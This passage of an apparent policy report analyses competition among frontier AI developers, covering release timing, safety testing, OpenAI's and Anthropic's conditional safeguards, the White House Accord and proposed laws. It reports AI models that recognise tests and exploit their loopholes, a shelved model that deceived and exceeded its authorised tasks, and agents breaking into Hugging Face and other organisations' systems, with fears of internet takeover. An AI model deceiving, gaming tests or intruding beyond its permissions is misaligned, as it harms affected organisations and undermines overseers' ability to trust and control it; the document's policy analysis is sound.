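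| | Structural biology | Emissions testing | Nuclear power | Banking | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | Other researchers | People who breathe the air | The owner, neighbours and taxpayers | Owners, depositors, other banks and taxpayers | Users for everyday faults, everyone for a catastrophe |
| Can buyers judge safety? | Mostly, from published scores | They prefer a lenient test | No, electricity is all alike | Poorly | For everyday faults, but not for rare dangers |
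| Can regulators judge it? | The archive scores every structure | Partly, but garages can cheat | Mostly, through inspectors on site | Partly, through capital and inspections | Only partly, and with immature tests |
| How often harm occurs | Often | Every day | Small incidents often, disasters very rarely | Failures fairly often, crises rarely | Small faults often, no catastrophe so far |
| What competitors seek | To publish first | Customers | Profit at the market price | Customers | Customers and a lead over rivals |

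The race in structural biology is the most similar to the one in frontier AI. In both, finishing first brings an extra reward, finishing second still brings some reward, and rivals can hide their progress. Emissions testing is the most similar in who bears the harm, because customers may prefer a product that endangers other people.

Nuclear power is the closest match to frontier AI in how often harm occurs. Small incidents are common enough to count, but they may be a poor guide to the worst accident. Banking is probably the closest match in what buyers and regulators can see, since depositors know little about a bank's loans and supervisors can measure some of the dangers better than others.

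None of the four cases involves a rare catastrophe that would destroy all the competitors. A banking crisis can spread from one bank to its rivals, but governments step in and most banks survive. An accident at one nuclear plant could lead a government to close the others, but it would not kill their owners.

An AI developer that would itself be harmed by a catastrophe has more reason to be careful than a garage owner, who hardly suffers from passing a car that pollutes too much. But garages, laboratories, power companies and banks fail often enough that people can count the failures and change the rules. AI developers and their regulators may have no such record before the first catastrophe.

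## What frontier developers have done under competition

Frontier developers have not yet faced a catastrophe, but they have made many smaller decisions under competitive pressure. In 2025 and 2026 they chose when to release models, how long to test them, which to hold back and which rules to support. Each of the five views implies a different pattern in these decisions.

### What each view predicts

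| View | Release timing | Testing | Safety spending | Common rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More developers add danger | Earlier as developers join | Shorter | A smaller share | All developers gain from them |
| Two rivals are enough | The keenest rival sets the pace | As loose as the least careful rival's | No clear prediction | All developers gain from a shared limit |
| Competition protects the public | Fast, with some waiting for others to go first | Thorough for faults that customers notice | Mostly on those faults | Leaders favour rules that burden challengers |
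| Rivals can restrain themselves | All hold back or all race | Open to outside inspection | No clear prediction | Developers want proof that others comply |
| Price the harm | Too early while outsiders bear the harm | Covers harm the developer would pay for | Mostly on that harm | Developers resist paying for the rest |

Fast releases and short tests are consistent with several views, so they are little help in deciding which is right. The views differ more clearly on how rivals respond when one developer holds back. In most of the race models, rivals largely carry on, whereas firms that can watch each other may follow its example.

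### Release dates and tests

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. It released GPT-5.1 after 97 days and GPT-5.2 after another 29. Google had released Gemini 3 about three weeks before GPT-5.2. The testing company Artificial Analysis reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Google released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026.

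Such short intervals fit an innovation race, but faster research would also produce them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. Suppose a developer spends 90 days building a model and 30 days testing it. If AI tools cut the building time to 30 days, the developer can release twice as often and still test each model for 30 days. If it instead keeps spending a quarter of the total time on testing, each model gets only 10 days. We therefore need to know how long developers test, as well as how often they release.

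Some evidence suggests that OpenAI has shortened its safety testing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 (*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*) that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its latest models, compared with several months previously. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient.

Tests have also become less informative for a reason unrelated to competition. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often recognise when someone is testing them and exploit loopholes in the tests. A developer may now need to test for longer to learn as much as before.

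Bengio and colleagues also found that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Customers are unlikely to pay more for such safeguards, so adding them is evidence against the idea that developers guard only against faults their customers notice. Fear of lawsuits or regulation could still explain the safeguards.

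### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to stay more careful than the rival.

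Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in 2025. The company reasoned that it would add little risk if a rival was already creating a serious risk. In version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of what its rivals did from what it recommended for the whole industry.

Anthropic's earlier reasoning holds if all products share one critical level, as in Polborn's model, but fails if each AI system is a separate source of danger. If a rival's system carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and a careful developer's carries 2 percent, the combined risk is about 12 percent. If the careful developer lets its own system's risk increase to 10 percent, the combined risk rises to 19 percent. OpenAI's conditions should prevent such an increase, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

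A conditional safeguard can also support restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm keeps to the safe pace partly because its rival would speed up if it didn't. Similarly, a developer that publicly reserves the right to relax its safeguards could discourage rivals from being careless, because they would gain less of an advantage. Such a clause is therefore consistent with both racing and trying to avoid a race.

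Anthropic did hold back alone in one case. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from public use because of safety concerns, but that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already matched its capabilities. Anthropic's caution thus kept those capabilities rare only briefly, as we would expect from the race models. But OpenAI had presumably started work on GPT-5.5 long before Anthropic's decision, so the model was not necessarily a response to it.

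### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks its users had authorised.

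OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so OpenAI was less than two months behind its original schedule. In Gan's contest, falling two months behind two tied rivals lowers a lab's chance of winning from 33 to 30 percent. The effect on current sales could be larger. Zhang and colleagues' estimates from the OpenRouter marketplace imply that a model two months ahead would outsell an equally priced rival by about 1.6 to 1. The delay was probably a real commercial sacrifice, though OpenAI could continue its research in the meantime.

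OpenAI may have made that sacrifice out of self-interest. Customers don't want a model that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, so releasing it might have cost the company more than waiting. In Choi and colleagues' economic model, even a firm that cares only about profit withholds a product once a test shows that it is unsafe. Holding back a model that customers wanted would be better evidence that a developer cares about outsiders. Anthropic's decision on Mythos comes closer to that, although a company can still earn money from a model it offers only to selected customers.

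In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings about safety months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' systems. The same week, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", while the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

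In November OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases. Outsiders can't check how long the delays are without knowing the release dates OpenAI would otherwise have chosen.

### Competing to be careful

Competition can reward care as well as speed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls this a "race to the top" and gives competition for staff as its main example. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, other companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

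This could work better than pressure from customers, because one customer among 100 million has almost no influence, while a developer may badly want to hire a particular researcher.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz questions how informative such messages are. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he points out that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, so other companies may overestimate how much recruits care about those practices. He also argues that by racing to build more powerful AI, Anthropic leads its rivals to race too, and that it could encourage good practices from second place. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, but thinks a leader has more influence over its rivals' safety practices.

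Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which fits Amodei's account. But a company gives up much less by publishing a plan than by delaying a release, and most of these companies' safety measures remain voluntary.

### The calls for a slower pace

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

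That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei cited two reasons for his September essay, the break-in and AI's growing ability to speed up its own development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet.

Amodei also said he had seen little point in a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could have learned little from studying them. He thinks current models are far more informative, and that another year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, each month of delay is worth more late in the race than early. Gan's baseline instead assumes that a month of safety research is equally productive throughout.

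Amodei proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
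- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Evaluators could reveal a developer's hidden progress to its rivals but would not directly slow anyone down.

Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, reports in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei's call within 24 hours. Martin thinks the companies see a prisoner's dilemma in which none wants to slow down without assurance about the others. Investors add to the pressure, and AI stocks fell that week. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. Developers have to outpace their competitors to earn a profit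 on that investment.

### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up:

- internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
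- an internal team to check that those controls work and that staff fix any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls
- an independent committee of the board to receive reports from the other three and make sure that the company acts on them

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and left open the possibility of later laws. The Accord created no new legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". It includes no penalties and no limit on speed, so Gan does not expect it to slow the race. According to Basu, Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

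The Accord soon led to more government pressure. By early December, the White House task force on AI had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). But an auditor who assesses a company's controls may see much less than an evaluator who works inside the company every day. Mills also reports concerns that evaluators have close ties to the industry and share funders with it. If rivals don't trust the auditors, audits will do little to persuade them that others are holding back.

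On November 9, six countries and ten companies signed a separate set of promises, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signers included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signers promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and Meta had signed the White House Accord six weeks earlier, so their absence does not necessarily mean they oppose outside testing.

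### Amodei's proposals for a law

Amodei published a more specific plan on November 30, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). He wants a law to require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and set a pace for frontier development. He still considers a complete pause unachievable and undesirable.

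One proposal would have developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If each generation takes six months and no other work moves forward during the wait, this would slow progress by a quarter to a third. If AI cut the time per generation to three months, the same wait would slow progress by 40 to 50 percent. The rule would therefore slow developers most when AI was speeding up their research most. It would slow them less if they could make progress with older models during the wait.

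Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", although Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI also wants to pace development. Rival leaders had quickly endorsed the general idea of a slowdown in September, when doing so committed them to very little.

### Relief from competition or protection from it

Anthropic's requests broadly fit the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which common rules relieve the pressure to trade safety for speed. The company volunteered for evaluators, which barely slowed it down, but it wants limits on speed to apply to its rivals too. A company mainly seeking protection from newcomers would probably prefer rules that burden newcomers more than the leaders.

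Several of Amodei's proposals don't fit that second motive well. A limit on AI's ability to improve itself would affect the leading developers first, and could weaken the feedback loop that, according to Korinek and Vipra, may widen their lead. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that complying with a federal law should not protect companies from lawsuits. An industry trying to shield itself would usually ask for a federal law that overrides stricter state laws and protects companies that comply from lawsuits.

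Other proposals would help Anthropic keep its position. Amodei argued in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A rule that slows every developer equally would keep the leader ahead. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also supports three bills intended to restrain China's AI development.

Amodei wants companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care, which would also leave some harm uncompensated. In the first section's example, a shortcut in testing caused an expected loss of 9 to other people. Under a fault-based rule, the developer would expect to pay for that loss only if a court was likely to find the shortcut careless. If competition had led every developer to take the same shortcut, a court might be more willing to accept it as reasonable. A developer that had to pay for all the harm it caused, regardless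 of fault, could not benefit from its rivals' low standards in this way.

Both explanations can be true, because the same rule can relieve pressure on the leaders and preserve their lead. We can judge the rule without knowing Amodei's motives by looking at whom it covers and what it costs challengers. That is harder if the rules are secret. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics feared the government was quietly deciding which developers got a head start.

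### Missing comparisons

Every frontier developer has rivals, so none can serve as a comparison case without competition. The studies of garages and inspection stations compared places with different numbers of competitors, but frontier developers all face roughly the same rivals at the same time. Comparing 2026 with an earlier year that had fewer competitors doesn't help much either, because the models and their dangers have also changed.

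Government involvement makes release dates harder to interpret. Axios reported in May that the White House was considering a formal role in checking new models before release. By December, Hashim and colleagues described a bill that would require a licence for each advanced model as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". A model may therefore be released late because its developer was waiting for officials rather than being cautious.

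Developers also disclose little about what they spend on safety. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and informing the public about AI's risks, but gives no figure. That phrase could describe devoting either 5 or 25 percent of compute to safety, a difference that matters considerably in Gan's model.

Counting accidents has a similar problem. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino, and OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed incidents. A company that looks harder for incidents and reports more of them will seem more dangerous than one that stays silent.

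Developers' responses to specific bills may soon provide better evidence than their general statements. A developer that supports a binding limit on its own models, and keeps supporting it when it is ahead, gives up more than one that signs a voluntary accord. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills in Congress that would create a regulator for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, which could improve the bills' chances, although Stanton thinks the White House may resist them.
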